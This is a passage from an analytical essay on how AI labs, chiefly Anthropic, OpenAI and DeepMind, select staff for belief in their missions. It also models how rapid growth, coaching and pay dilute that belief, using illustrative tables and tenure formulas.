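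The study gives only limited support for Anthropic hiring for commitment indefinitely. The median firm in the sample had 89 employees in 1996, and Hannan thought the model came under strain as firms grew. He told Rigoglioso (2007) that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better at scale, but that switching to them "proves to be dangerous". The bigger problem is that the study measured whether firms survived, not whether they kept to a purpose. A founder who wants people to stay until retirement would regard a resignation on principle as a failure, but one may sometimes be necessary for the mission. Love of the company can also keep people there after it has given up what they joined for.

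### Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic asks applicants about their motives before anyone meets them. Fortune (2025) described an application form with the question "Why Anthropic?", which applicants had to answer in 200 to 400 words without AI. The company also uses its mission in recruiting more openly than most companies do. Axios counted six uses of the word "mission" on its careers page, which outlines the interview process.

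Every candidate at Anthropic goes through a culture interview with an employee whom colleagues have nominated for the task. *万亿美元AI公司，面试时禁止使用AI* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the interviewer can come from any department, so someone in marketing might assess an engineer. One advantage is that the marketer, unlike a manager who urgently needs an engineer, has no reason to overlook the candidate's views. A former employee told Axios that the company suggests the questions but does not fully script them.

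The questions become more personal as the interview goes on. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, has said on a podcast that she likes to ask what unusual beliefs a candidate holds, and when the candidate has stuck to one in an uncomfortable situation. Interviewers also ask about a moral dilemma the candidate has faced. Kevin Landucci, a careers coach in California, told Huxiu that interviewers keep asking what the candidate thought and did at the time, and how the candidate judges it now. Candidates tell him that this feels invasive and unlike any other job interview.

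One applicant told Axios that an interviewer asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the decision sent the stock to zero. Other applicants remember a milder version of the question, about safety trade-offs that might reduce revenue. Interviewers may choose their own words, which would explain the difference.

Huxiu says that the interviewer has a veto, so a candidate who has passed every technical round can still be rejected at this one. An engineer who applied told The Information that a recruiter had said only a small percentage of applicants get through unscathed. The engineer also said that, for many candidates, recruiters contact former colleagues and friends to ask about their character.

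Anthropic makes successful candidates a fixed offer and does not negotiate. This prevents pay from depending on bargaining skill, and it may put off people who enjoy bargaining. But a fixed offer can still be very generous, and an applicant can accept one without caring about the mission.

Accounts differ on when the stock question began. Two former employees told Axios that it was not previously part of the process, but posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, indicate that candidates heard it in 2025. Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic has had a culture interview "since day one". These accounts could all be true if the question was added to the interview later and became common only after the two former employees left. A loosely scripted question may also have no clear starting date. The date matters because a question from the early days would reflect the founders' original model,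 while one from 2025 looks more like a response to the company's sudden wealth.

The question is also a poor test of belief. One applicant wrote on Blind that they had honestly said they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Someone who believes in the mission has to accept losing a fortune when the mission calls for it, but they don't have to be happy about it, and people who accept a sacrifice are usually sorry about the loss. An interviewer who marks candidates down for admitting this will favour those who are unusually saintly or who know what to say.

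According to Huxiu, a researcher who applied in 2025 did not pass the interview. The interviewer asked one question after another and interrupted whenever an answer stopped adding anything new. The researcher talked about concrete, present risks, such as people becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots, and the interviewer apparently found these concerns superficial. This is one person's account, and rejected candidates seldom learn the whole reason. If it is right, though, the interview selects not only for conscience but also for the view that the AI harm to fear most is a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

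Staff turnover is weak evidence of whether the interview works. Huxiu cites figures from the investment firm SignalFire, which found that 80% of Anthropic's employees stay at least two years, the highest rate among its peers. It also found that engineers were 8 times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way, and 11 times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the reverse. The flow between labs is impressive, but the retention rate is only slightly higher than the Stanford start-ups' 13% annual turnover would produce, which is about 76% after two years. People also have reasons other than belief in the mission to stay at a company whose value is rising so fast.

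### How well an interview can sort people

Even a good interview makes two kinds of mistake, rejecting some believers and passing some people who don't believe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 out of every 100 applicants are believers, and that the interview passes 80% of believers and 30% of everyone else. Then 32 believers and 18 others pass, so 64% of those who pass are believers. In general, if $b$ is the share of believers among applicants, $p$ the share of believers who pass and $q$ the share of others who pass, the share of believers among those who pass is

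$$\frac{bp}{bp + (1-b)q}$$

If non-believers hire coaches and this raises their pass rate to 60%, the same 32 believers pass, but so do 36 non-believers, and the share of believers among those hired falls to 47%. Without any interview it would be 40%, so the benefit of interviewing shrinks from 24 percentage points to 7.

| Invented case | Believers among applicants | Believers who pass | Others who pass | Believers among those who pass |
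| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 40% | 80% | 30% | 64% |
| Others get coaching | 40% | 80% | 60% | 47% |
| Stricter interview, no coaching | 40% | 50% | 10% | 77% |
| Fewer believers apply, no coaching | 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Fewer believers apply, others get coaching | 20% | 80% | 60% | 25% |

Axios, citing Bloomberg, reports that some candidates already pay thousands of dollars for private coaching or for mock interviews with engineers from leading AI companies. Aline Lerner, founder of an interview preparation firm, said a few thousand dollars is a sensible price for a salary $200,000 higher. Much of this money presumably goes on technical practice, but Landucci also has advice for the culture interview. He tells candidates to show real discomfort and to pick a dilemma, such as a disputed decision about users' data, that is serious enough to make someone hesitate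 but not so serious that it threatens a company's foundations. Sincere candidates would probably pass more often too if they took this advice. But if coaching raised their pass rate to 95% while 60% of the others passed, believers would still make up only 51% of those who passed.

Publicizing an interview question has much the same effect as coaching applicants, but is free. Since August 2026, anyone preparing for an interview at Anthropic has been able to read about the stock question and work out the expected answer. The company could keep writing new questions, but applicants would post those on Blind.

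The lower rows of the table may matter more. When Anthropic was small and obscure, people mostly had to care about AI safety to have heard of it. In February 2026 a human resources specialist in London announced on LinkedIn that she had joined, and received more than 1,000 connection requests and over 200 messages. Huxiu reports that she had to post again to ask job-seekers to stop phoning her. When a company becomes this desirable an employer, the attraction stage of Schneider's cycle works against the founders. More applicants come for reasons other than the mission, so the share of believers among recruits can fall even if the company doesn't lower its standards.

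A stricter interview could compensate. In the example, it raises the share of believers among those who pass to 77%, but it also turns away half of the believers, and the company needs about 385 applicants instead of 200 to find 100 who pass. Anthropic can probably manage this better than most employers. It would be harder for roles that few people can fill, and those are the roles in which a person's beliefs are most likely to affect what the lab builds.

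Calls to former colleagues and friends are probably the strongest part of Anthropic's process. A coach can help a candidate tell the story of her moral quandary better, but he can't change what she did or what her old colleagues remember. Having once given up a bonus on principle is better evidence than saying she wouldn't mind losing her shares. Unfortunately, the calls also favour candidates with friends in the field, and those candidates are more likely to share the callers' views.

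### OpenAI: from pay to interviews

OpenAI's best-known method was to socialise staff into the mission. The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at its office for a profile in MIT Technology Review. The Next Web (2020), summarising her report, described the Charter as a sacred text that Brockman recited like scripture, and said that staff pay depended on how closely they followed it. Skill and results presumably counted as well. Tying pay to the Charter could help the mission if managers gave a raise to someone who had used it to stop a bad project. But managers also decided who had absorbed the Charter, so an employee who thought her manager was violating it had to expect him to mark her down.

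Paying people to believe in the mission also makes their belief harder to measure. If employees who can quote the Charter earn more than those who can't, people will learn to quote it. Some may come to believe what they repeat, as people often do, but the company can no longer tell which ones.

Staff in that period disagreed about when AGI would arrive. *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) describes an annual vote on the question, which employees mostly treated as a fun way to bond. Estimates varied widely, with half of the lab expecting AGI within 15 years. People could evidently work together on AGI under the same Charter while disagreeing about whether it was close.

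In principle, OpenAI still selects for belief in its mission. Its *Interview guide* says the company wants people who are "passionate about collaboratively building safe AGI for all of humanity". In practice, the filter seems to have been weak. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and left in 2024, said in 2026 that the company had hired many people who were ignorant of its mission. Being ignorant of the mission is different from disagreeing with it, and a recruit who has never thought about it might come to believe in it if colleagues explained it to her. But the more such recruits there are, the fewer colleagues there are who can explain it.

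In October 2026 OpenAI began piloting a "mission interview", starting with candidates for marketing and human resources, according to *OpenAI is piloting a 'mission interview' for candidates* (Forlini, 2026). As at Anthropic, the interviewer comes from a different team, and OpenAI is setting up a training programme to certify employees to conduct the interviews. The company says the interview is meant to show how candidates think, including how they weigh trade-offs, and to let them explain how they would contribute to the mission. Forlini compares it to the use of "bar raisers" at Amazon, interviewers from outside the hiring team who check candidates against Amazon's leadership principles.

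Human resources is a sensible place to start, because people who believe in the mission may look for the same belief in everyone they later recruit. Marketing is harder to explain. The choice may just be cautious, since OpenAI would not lose a star researcher if the experiment failed there. But the pilot leaves out the people who train models and decide whether they are safe to release. OpenAI also had about 8,000 employees and 830 vacancies at the time, so even if every new recruit took the interview, most of the workforce would not have taken it.

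An OpenAI representative told Forlini that there is no "right" answer, but Forlini doesn't say whether a candidate can fail. The interview can still be a useful filter for judgement if interviewers reward good reasoning whatever the conclusion. If no answer can lead to rejection, it isn't a hiring filter, though it would at least show recruits that the company has a mission.

OpenAI at first paid people partly for adherence to the Charter, then hired many who didn't know the mission, and later began testing for it again. The Stanford research gives some reason to worry about this sequence, because similar changes in its sample tended to drive out long-serving staff. OpenAI has not failed as a business, so if the findings apply to it, the changes are more likely to have harmed its long-serving staff than its chances of survival.

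### DeepMind's academic networks

DeepMind recruited many of its first researchers through a small network of doctoral supervisors and their students. Hassabis and Legg had met as researchers at University College London. The 2013 paper that introduced DQN, the Atari-playing program, had seven authors, including former doctoral students of Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yann LeCun in New York, Richard Sutton in Alberta and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Switzerland. Legg had earned his doctorate at Schmidhuber's institute.

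A supervisor who has worked with a student for four years knows far more about her than an interviewer can learn in an hour, and coaching can't change what he has seen. But he is best placed to judge whether she is a good scientist. DeepMind resembled the Stanford study's star model, in which firms hire for potential and trust people to follow the standards of their profession. Baron and colleagues note that this model closely resembles academic science. They found it in 42% of start-ups in medical technology and research, and in under 2% of the others.

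In its first years, DeepMind's hiring selected for people who believed AGI was possible, without anyone designing it to. Most academics in 2010 found talk of AGI slightly embarrassing, so a young researcher who joined a company devoted to it risked some of her reputation, and people who did not take the idea seriously had little reason to join. Joining therefore was evidence of belief, though it became much weaker evidence as the field grew respectable and salaries rose. It was never strong evidence that a recruit shared the founders' view that a single patient project should build AGI. Sutskever, who came out of Hinton's group in Toronto, helped to found OpenAI, which ended DeepMind's hopes of being the only such project.

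After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab could hire through the same networks with far more money. That October it acquired two companies that had grown out of research at Oxford and hired all seven of their founders, three of whom kept posts at the university. Researchers could now join DeepMind and earn a large company's salary without giving up their academic careers. This made recruitment much easier, but it also made accepting a job weaker evidence of what a researcher believed.

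The merger with Google Brain in 2023 changed the workforce more abruptly, because it brought in people who had passed Google's interviews rather than DeepMind's. Google has long assessed candidates for what it calls "Googleyness", which includes working well with others and coping with uncertainty. This tests candidates' values, but not their belief in AGI or in DeepMind's way of building it. Google's latest change, in 2026, was to begin letting candidates use Gemini, its AI model, in technical interviews so that interviewers can assess their skill with AI, or "AI fluency", according to Huxiu. Anthropic bans AI from all five rounds of its own interviews.

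It is unclear from outside how far Google's procedures now govern hiring at Google DeepMind. Job-seekers' guides advise candidates to talk about the mission, but it is unknown whether the lab has ever rejected a strong researcher because of her views on it. If the lab relies on scientific reputation instead, it probably gets people with strong professional standards, who might refuse to fake a result but have no particular opinion on whether Google should be building AGI.

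### Filtering out useful dissent

Even a filter that selected perfectly for belief in the mission would have a drawback, because people who agree about what matters are likely to overlook the same things. In their review of the research on diverse workforces, Jackson and Chung report more conflict, less cohesion and higher turnover, but also more innovation and better strategic decisions. Most of that research is about age, sex, education and ethnicity rather than beliefs, so it is only a rough guide here. Still, it is plausible that the pattern holds for beliefs too. People who share a worldview can work together quickly, but that speed is a serious disadvantage if they are doing the wrong thing.

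OpenAI told Forlini that skepticism, disagreement and intellectual diversity are welcome in its mission interview. Landucci, a coach, says Anthropic's interviewers test whether candidates dare to question the company and how it pursues its mission, and that a well-reasoned challenge counts strongly in a candidate's favour. This is Landucci's impression rather than Anthropic's stated policy, but it fits Daniela Amodei's question about unusual beliefs, which favours candidates who hold firm under pressure, whatever the belief.

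Candidates can also learn to fake disagreement. Once they know that a challenge scores well, they will prepare one that sounds brave but offends nobody, as Landucci's advice to choose a moderately serious dilemma already suggests. A real challenge is more awkward. The researcher who talked about emotional dependence on chatbots was in effect disagreeing with Anthropic about which harms deserve attention, but that did not count as a well-reasoned challenge. A safety team whose members all think such harms are superficial will probably be slow to notice them in its own products.

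A more radical dissenter may pass the filter more easily. An employee who thinks AGI is near and dangerous, and doubts that her lab should be building it, could answer the stock question sincerely. She would be delighted if Anthropic gave up on AI for safety reasons, whatever it did to the share price. She takes catastrophe seriously, has probably faced a moral quandary or two, and can give a well-reasoned criticism of the company. She doesn't hold mission belief in Anthropic by the definition used here, but interviewers would have trouble telling her from someone who does.

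That is probably good for the lab, since she is the colleague most likely to object when a launch looks reckless. But getting her through the interview is only the second stage of Schneider's cycle, and she still has to stay. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, got through Anthropic's hiring process but resigned over safety in September 2026. If people like him keep leaving, Anthropic could hire as many of them as it likes and still end up with a staff comfortable with its decisions.

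## What fast growth does to a workforce of believers

Anthropic probably hired about a hundred people in the week Jacob Coxon resigned. At that pace, what the staff believe depends more on who arrives than on who leaves. If newcomers are less likely to believe in the mission than the people already there, the share of believers falls even if nobody changes their mind. This is usually called dilution, and outsiders can estimate roughly how fast it happens.

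### Headcount and revenue

The labs rarely publish their headcounts, so the figures come from filings, reporters and former staff. Anthropic's recent figures are the most reliable because they come from its prospectus, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) summarises. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that in 2023 Anthropic had grown from 85 people to 300, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770. OpenAI's later figures come from Forlini and from *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) by Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked there for about a year.

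Most revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are annualised, meaning the company multiplies a recent month's revenue by twelve. For a fast-growing company, this gives a much higher number than the year's actual revenue. InterCapital, an investment firm, tracks Anthropic's annualised revenue. DeepMind's revenue figures come from the accounts its London company files in the UK.

| Year | OpenAI staff | OpenAI revenue | Anthropic staff | Anthropic revenue | DeepMind staff | DeepMind revenue |
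| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 375 (early 2023) | $28 million | 85 (start of 2023) | Close to zero | Over 1,000 | £1.1 billion |
| 2023 | 770 (November) | $2 billion, annualised | 300 (late in the year) | $0.1 billion, annualised | Merged with Google Brain in April | £1.5 billion, partly comparable |
| 2024 | Just over 1,000 (May) | $6 billion, annualised | 940 (December) | $1 billion, annualised | About 4,000, including Brain | Not comparable |
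| 2025 | Over 3,000 (summer) | $20 billion, annualised | About 1,800 (autumn) | $9 billion, annualised | Unknown | Not comparable |
| 2026 | 8,000 (October) | $24 billion, annualised (March) | 5,300 (September) | About $33 billion in nine months | Unknown | Not comparable |

DeepMind's staff figures from before and after its April 2023 merger with Google Brain are not comparable. Until then, the UK company was more or less the whole lab, apart from some smaller offices abroad. Many of the researchers who joined in the merger worked for Google in the United States, so the UK accounts now cover only part of Google DeepMind. The estimate of 4,000 staff is based on TIME's report that the 200 people who signed the 2024 letter against military contracts were about 5% of the lab.

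DeepMind's revenue was never much like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, because nearly all of it came from other Alphabet companies paying for research. It rose from £54 million in 2017 to about £1.3 billion in 2021 without DeepMind having to win many outside customers.

Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold in 21 months, and its revenue grew even faster. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times the figure a year earlier, and EconoTimes reports that revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to over $6.6 million in a year. Revenue grew 45% over the third quarter, which Mowshowitz called "not good growth". A company with that much demand has strong reasons to hire quickly, and each month spent looking for a more committed candidate costs it more than it used to.

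### From research to sales

Growth also changed what the staff do. Nolan points out that Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. French-Owen similarly describes early OpenAI as a group of scientists and tinkerers who more or less accidentally built a hugely popular consumer app.

The best comparison of what the labs have hired for since then is *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter article apparently from around the end of 2025. It used an AI agent to sort every job on the three labs' careers pages. Sales and related work made up about 40% of open roles at both Anthropic and OpenAI but only 6% at DeepMind, where 36% were in research. OpenAI had ten named research teams but only seven open research jobs.

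The broad sales category includes marketing, partnerships and engineers who install systems at customers' offices. OpenAI was seeking 25 of these engineers and Anthropic about two. Vacancies are also an imperfect guide to staff, since labs often find senior researchers through private contacts. But these companies hire so fast that their mix of staff soon resembles their mix of vacancies. If sales accounts for 10% of a lab's staff and 40% of its recruits, and the lab grows as fast as OpenAI, sales will make up about 36% of its staff within two years.

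Someone in sales can believe in the mission as firmly as any researcher, but her job gives her different reasons to act. A safety researcher may see a two-month launch delay as ordinary prudence, while the salesperson has to call the customers she promised an earlier date. Each will hear mostly from colleagues in the same position.

DeepMind has avoided much of this because Google does the selling, but it was advertising 20 product jobs on the Gemini app, some of them focused on user growth and making money. Still, a researcher there is more likely to feel commercial pressure from Google's management than from immediate colleagues.

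Junior people also fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, an internal study by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026). AI agents had taken over much of the routine work, and by August the agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour the employees worked themselves. Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement.

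AI's effect on hiring could both weaken and protect belief in the mission. Experienced recruits probably arrive with firmer opinions, so Anthropic has less chance to persuade them and depends more on choosing the right ones. But some managers told the researchers that they had hired fewer people because of AI. Without AI agents, Anthropic would presumably have needed an even larger workforce, which would have diluted belief in the mission further.

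### How long the typical employee has been there

A simple model shows how growth affects tenure, the time an employee has spent at the company so far. In this model, headcount grows at a constant rate $g$, and everyone is equally likely to leave at any time, at a constant rate $a$.

If a company has $N$ employees now, it had $Ne^{-gt}$ of them $t$ years ago. A fraction $e^{-at}$ of those people are still there. Multiplying the two and dividing by $N$ gives the share of today's staff who were present $t$ years ago:

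$$e^{-(g+a)t}$$

Median tenure is the value of $t$ at which this share equals one half:

$$t_{\text{median}} = \frac{\ln 2}{g+a}$$

Growth and departures have the same effect on median tenure in this formula. A company that doubles every year and never loses anyone has a median tenure of one year, and so does a company that stays the same size and replaces half its staff every year.

OpenAI grew from 770 people in November 2023 to about 8,000 in October 2026, multiplying its staff by about 2.25 each year on average.

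The exit rate, $a$, is harder to estimate. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reported retention of 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The figures come from SignalFire, an investment firm, which draws them from a large database of professional profiles. If 67% of OpenAI's recruits are still there two years after joining, then $e^{-2a} = 0.67$ and $a$ is about 0.20, so about 18% of staff leave in a year.

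At those rates, median tenure at OpenAI is about eight months. Only about 5% of current staff, some 430 people, were there when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, so nearly all employees know about the crisis only secondhand. Even if nobody had left since then, the share who were there would be below 10%.

Nolan gives the retention figures as rates "for employees hired over the last two years", which could mean the share of everyone hired in that period who was still there at the end. Many of those people would have joined only a few months earlier, so losing a third of them would imply a much higher exit rate, about 0.6 a year, which means nearly half the staff would leave every year.

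French-Owen's account of OpenAI fits the ordinary meaning, survival for two years, much better than the other reading. He joined when the company had a little over 1,000 people. A year later it had more than 3,000, and he was in the top 30% by tenure. The model predicts 27% with the ordinary meaning's exit rate of 0.20 and 18% with the other reading's rate of 0.6.

SignalFire's report is also from mid-2025, before most of today's OpenAI and Anthropic employees had joined, and it can't show why people stay. DeepMind, for instance, reportedly made some researchers wait six to twelve months on full pay before joining a rival. That discourages leaving, and researchers may still list DeepMind as their employer while they wait.

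### How the share of believers falls

The same two rates govern dilution. Call the share of believers among staff $b$ and the share among new recruits $h$. Over a short period the company has to hire enough people to cover both its growth and its departures, which comes to $g+a$ times its current staff per year. If believers and non-believers leave at the same rate, and nobody changes her mind, the share of believers changes as follows:

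$$\frac{db}{dt} = (g+a)(h-b)$$

Starting from $b_0$, it reaches this level after $t$ years:

$$b(t) = h + (b_0 - h)\,e^{-(g+a)t}$$

As a lab hires, its share of believers moves toward the share among its recruits, and the gap between the two shrinks in proportion to the share of old staff who remain. If a lab where 90% of the staff are believers starts hiring people of whom only 50% are, and it grows and loses people at OpenAI's rates, its share of believers falls to 65% after one year and 55% after two. The 90% and the 50% are invented, since nobody has measured either figure at any of the labs.

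Two of the assumptions are clearly too simple, because colleagues persuade some newcomers and believers may leave sooner than other people, for instance by resigning on principle. The table shows the effect of changing each assumption on its own. Every case starts with a workforce that is 90% believers, and 50% of recruits are believers. In the case with persuasion, non-believers become believers at a rate of 0.5 a year, so 39% of those who stay for a year are persuaded. In the cases where believers leave faster, they leave at a rate of 0.3 a year and everyone else at 0.1.

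| Invented case | After one year | After two years | Eventually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's growth and exit rates | 65% | 55% | 50% |
| The same, and colleagues persuade newcomers | 72% | 68% | 67% |
| The same as the first case, but believers leave faster | 61% | 51% | 45% |
| No growth, equal exit rates | 83% | 77% | 50% |
| No growth, believers leave faster | 78% | 69% | 25% |

Persuasion helps, but much less than it would in a stable company. In a lab that had stopped growing, the same rate of persuasion would eventually bring the share of believers to 86%, compared with 67% here, because newcomers would have longer to hear the arguments before more people arrived. To hold the share at 90% while growing this fast, colleagues would have to win over the average non-believing recruit in about three months. That would be difficult because half of those colleagues have been there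 for less than eight months.

 

In a lab growing as OpenAI has, faster departures among believers lower their share of the workforce by only four or five percentage points. In a lab that has stopped growing, they eventually halve it, from 50% to 25%, though this takes many years. A young lab can therefore lose its most principled people with little visible effect on the workforce as a whole until hiring slows.

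The share of believers among recruits probably doesn't stay constant either. As in Schneider's cycle, existing staff choose the next recruits, and at OpenAI's pace of growth most of the people choosing are recent arrivals. If they care less about the mission, they may look for that commitment less in recruits. The 50% would then fall too, and the share of believers across the whole lab would keep moving toward that lower figure.

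Dilution lowers the share of believers, but their number can still rise. If the lab in the first row of the table began with 1,000 people, 900 of them believers, it would have about 5,100 people two years later, including about 2,800 believers. Whether that is better or worse depends on what the believers need to do. Thirty engineers who refuse to work on a reckless launch may be enough to stop it if it depends on them, however many salespeople the company has. The share matters more in shaping what colleagues regard as normal.

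Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that he would rather have 100 people who are all talented and aligned with the mission than 1,000 people of whom 200 are and the rest are random employees of big technology companies. The larger group has twice as many believers, but he argued that people who trust each other's motives need fewer rules and waste less effort on internal politics. In remarks that Contrary Research covers, he also said that Anthropic had grown from about 300 people to 950 that year and had then slowed its hiring on purpose.

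The slowdown didn't last. Anthropic's headcount roughly doubled by the following autumn and tripled in the year after that. Amodei may still hold the same view but have decided that the company couldn't stay at the frontier with 1,000 people. If so, the growth was a downside of the strategy of leading that he leaves out of his argument for the race to the top.

### Anthropic's nine months and DeepMind's merger

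On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that its median employee had worked there for about nine months. He argued that a company that publicly claims a mission may come under strain when so many of its employees are new, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026).

Growth alone could produce the nine-month tenure that Kedrosky estimated for Anthropic. The company's staff grew at a rate of about 0.99 a year between the end of 2024 and 30 September 2026, so median tenure would be a little over eight months even if nobody had ever left. Adding an exit rate of 0.11, which is what 80% retention over two years implies, lowers it to between seven and eight months. Kedrosky based his estimate on the company's age and growth, so it provides no separate evidence of whether employees are unhappy.

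By this estimate, nearly half of the people at Anthropic in September 2026 had joined after the week in February when the company refused the Pentagon's demand and withdrew its promise to pause. At most 6% were there when it first made that promise in 2023. An employee who joined in the summer may know about both decisions, but she never relied on the old policy and didn't hear what managers said about it at the time, so she is less likely to feel that the company broke its word to her.

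DeepMind's share of believers probably fell mostly in one step, when the lab merged with Google Brain. If a lab where 80% of the staff share a belief merges with an equally large one where 40% do, the share immediately falls to 60%, without any new hires. Median tenure would not reveal the drop, because many people from Google Brain had been at Google for years. They were new only to DeepMind's idea of what the lab was for, and unlike new graduates, they already had a culture of their own.

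Nobody has published figures for belief in either group, and some of Brain's researchers may well have believed in AGI more firmly than their new colleagues. If Google DeepMind has grown slowly since the merger, its staff have had more time to influence each other than staff at the other two labs. That influence could have restored the founders' outlook or replaced it with Google's.

### What people inside have noticed

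French-Owen's account of OpenAI supports the idea that belief varies with tenure. He observed that people's goals differed greatly depending on how long they had been there and which part of the company they worked in. The longer someone had been there, the more likely she was to see OpenAI as a research lab or a nonprofit for the public good. Dilution through fast growth would produce this pattern, although longer-serving staff may also have held that view because they were more often researchers.

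He thought everyone he met was trying to do the right thing, and that outsiders underestimated how many people worked on safety. Most of that work dealt with practical problems such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons, and less of it with the risk that an AI might seek power. The newer staff may have kept the general aim of doing good while losing some of the founders' more specific fears. Whether that counts as losing the mission depends on how central one thinks those fears are to it.

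He also wrote that almost everything breaks when a company triples in a year, including how it communicates, organises teams and hires. Some of what looks like fading belief may just be the effect of this disruption. A manager with 20 new people and no working process for approving launches can fully believe in the mission and still make a careless decision.

Nolan's five sources said that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Vendrov, who knew the company when it was small, now calls it a massive organisation with "many silos and secrets" and admits that he has little idea what happens there. Silos make dilution worse in a way the model leaves out, because believers scattered among teams that don't talk to each other may each conclude that they are the only ones left.

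Anthropic's survey of its own staff might seem to contradict this. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. About a quarter of the company, 1,334 employees, took part, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026).

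Longer-serving employees alone can't account for this agreement. If half of the respondents had joined within the previous eight months, at least 82% of those newcomers must have expected such a discovery, even if all their longer-serving colleagues did. So one belief typical of the early company has remained almost as common through a fivefold expansion.

But this is a belief about what AI will be able to do, while mission belief is about whether this lab should be the one to build it. Coxon could have agreed with the 91% and still resigned. An employee who joined only for the money could also agree, since expecting a company's product to make Nobel-level discoveries soon is a strong financial reason to own its shares.

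Staff can also see evidence every day that the technology works. In the same survey, 59% said that AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. But engineers can't see in a normal working day whether humanity is better off because Anthropic exists. New recruits can therefore come to believe in the technology through their own work, while whether they believe in the mission depends much more on whom the company hires and what they hear from colleagues.

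Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic in the late summer of 2026, came to doubt that. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes its author as an "early employee" who joined in October 2024. The description is fair, because fewer than one in five of the people working there by September 2026 could have joined before the end of 2024, but it also shows how quickly an employee becomes a veteran.

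Zarkesh blames the way sincere people reason, not dilution. Zarkesh writes in the letter that few people leave, that Anthropic still selects for altruism, and that its leaders are sincere. But sincere people who think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, Zarkesh argues, have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. Working with intelligent, well-meaning colleagues who shared the same biases made those biases harder to notice, and Zarkesh saw how strong they had been only after leaving.

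This is the view of one researcher, who led an infrastructure team and may have met few of the newcomers in sales. But if this view is right, careful hiring and slower growth would not have prevented the drift that Zarkesh objects to. They would have kept the share of believers high, and believers were the most convinced by the case for moving faster.

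## Pay, shares and the motives of staff

An employee who thinks her lab should move faster also gets richer if it does. When the mission and her financial interest both favor staying, we learn almost nothing about her motives from her decision to stay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of believers in the mission and 90% of non-believers would stay at a lab whose value is rising fast. Learning that she stayed then raises the probability that she is a believer from 50% to 51%. It doesn't show that she is greedy either, since nearly everyone stays. Employees' choices can reveal much about their motives only when money and the mission favor different options.

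### Why believers work for less

On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman emailed Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone joining, and suggested raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He thought they were "all motivated by the mission here" but wanted to signal that OpenAI would look after them. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founders, told Wired that he had turned down offers of two or three times what he considered his market value.

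Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), explain why an employer can hire such people cheaply. In their model, a worker chooses how much effort $e$ to put into a project, and $e$ is also the probability that the project succeeds. The effort costs her $e^2/2$. If the project succeeds, she receives a bonus $b$, and if she cares about the mission she also gets satisfaction worth $\theta$ to her. Her best choice is

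$$e = b + \theta$$

Motivation therefore replaces bonus pay one for one. If success is worth $\pi$ to the employer and the worker has no good alternative, the employer does best by offering a bonus of $(\pi-\theta)/2$, or nothing at all if she values success more than the employer does. If she could get a job worth $u$ elsewhere, and $u$ is high enough, the employer has to raise the bonus to $\sqrt{2u}-\theta$ to keep her. (This version sets the fixed wage at zero.)

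In the table, success is worth 0.5 to the lab, and the believer's satisfaction is worth 0.3 to her. The good outside offer is worth 0.125.

| Invented case | Believer's bonus | Non-believer's bonus | Believer's chance of success | Non-believer's chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor outside offers | 0.10 | 0.25 | 40% | 25% |
| Good outside offers | 0.20 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |

When outside offers are poor, the believer accepts lower pay and is more productive. When outside offers improve, she still accepts lower pay, but the two work equally hard, so nobody can tell from their work which of them believes in the mission. If the lab pays everyone the 0.50 that the non-believer demands, the believer gets more than she needs and the job appeals to people who don't care about the mission.

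Employers can also substitute money and mission for each other. Besley and Ghatak show that an employer who moves the mission closer to what the workers want can spend less on bonuses. By the same logic, a lab that has become rich can pay for the effort it used to get by keeping to its purpose, so it has less to lose by disappointing staff who believe in that purpose.

Besley and Ghatak cite some evidence for the basic idea from research on American hospitals, where nonprofits tie managers' pay to performance less than for-profits do, though the link grew stronger as competition increased. But their 2005 model treats motivation as fixed, so high pay can hide belief but never weaken it. Besley and Ghatak (2016), in *Markets Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation*, instead let the mix of motivated and selfish workers change through socialisation. The 2005 model also assumes that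 workers have no wealth, which no longer describes people at AI labs well.

### How OpenAI and DeepMind pay

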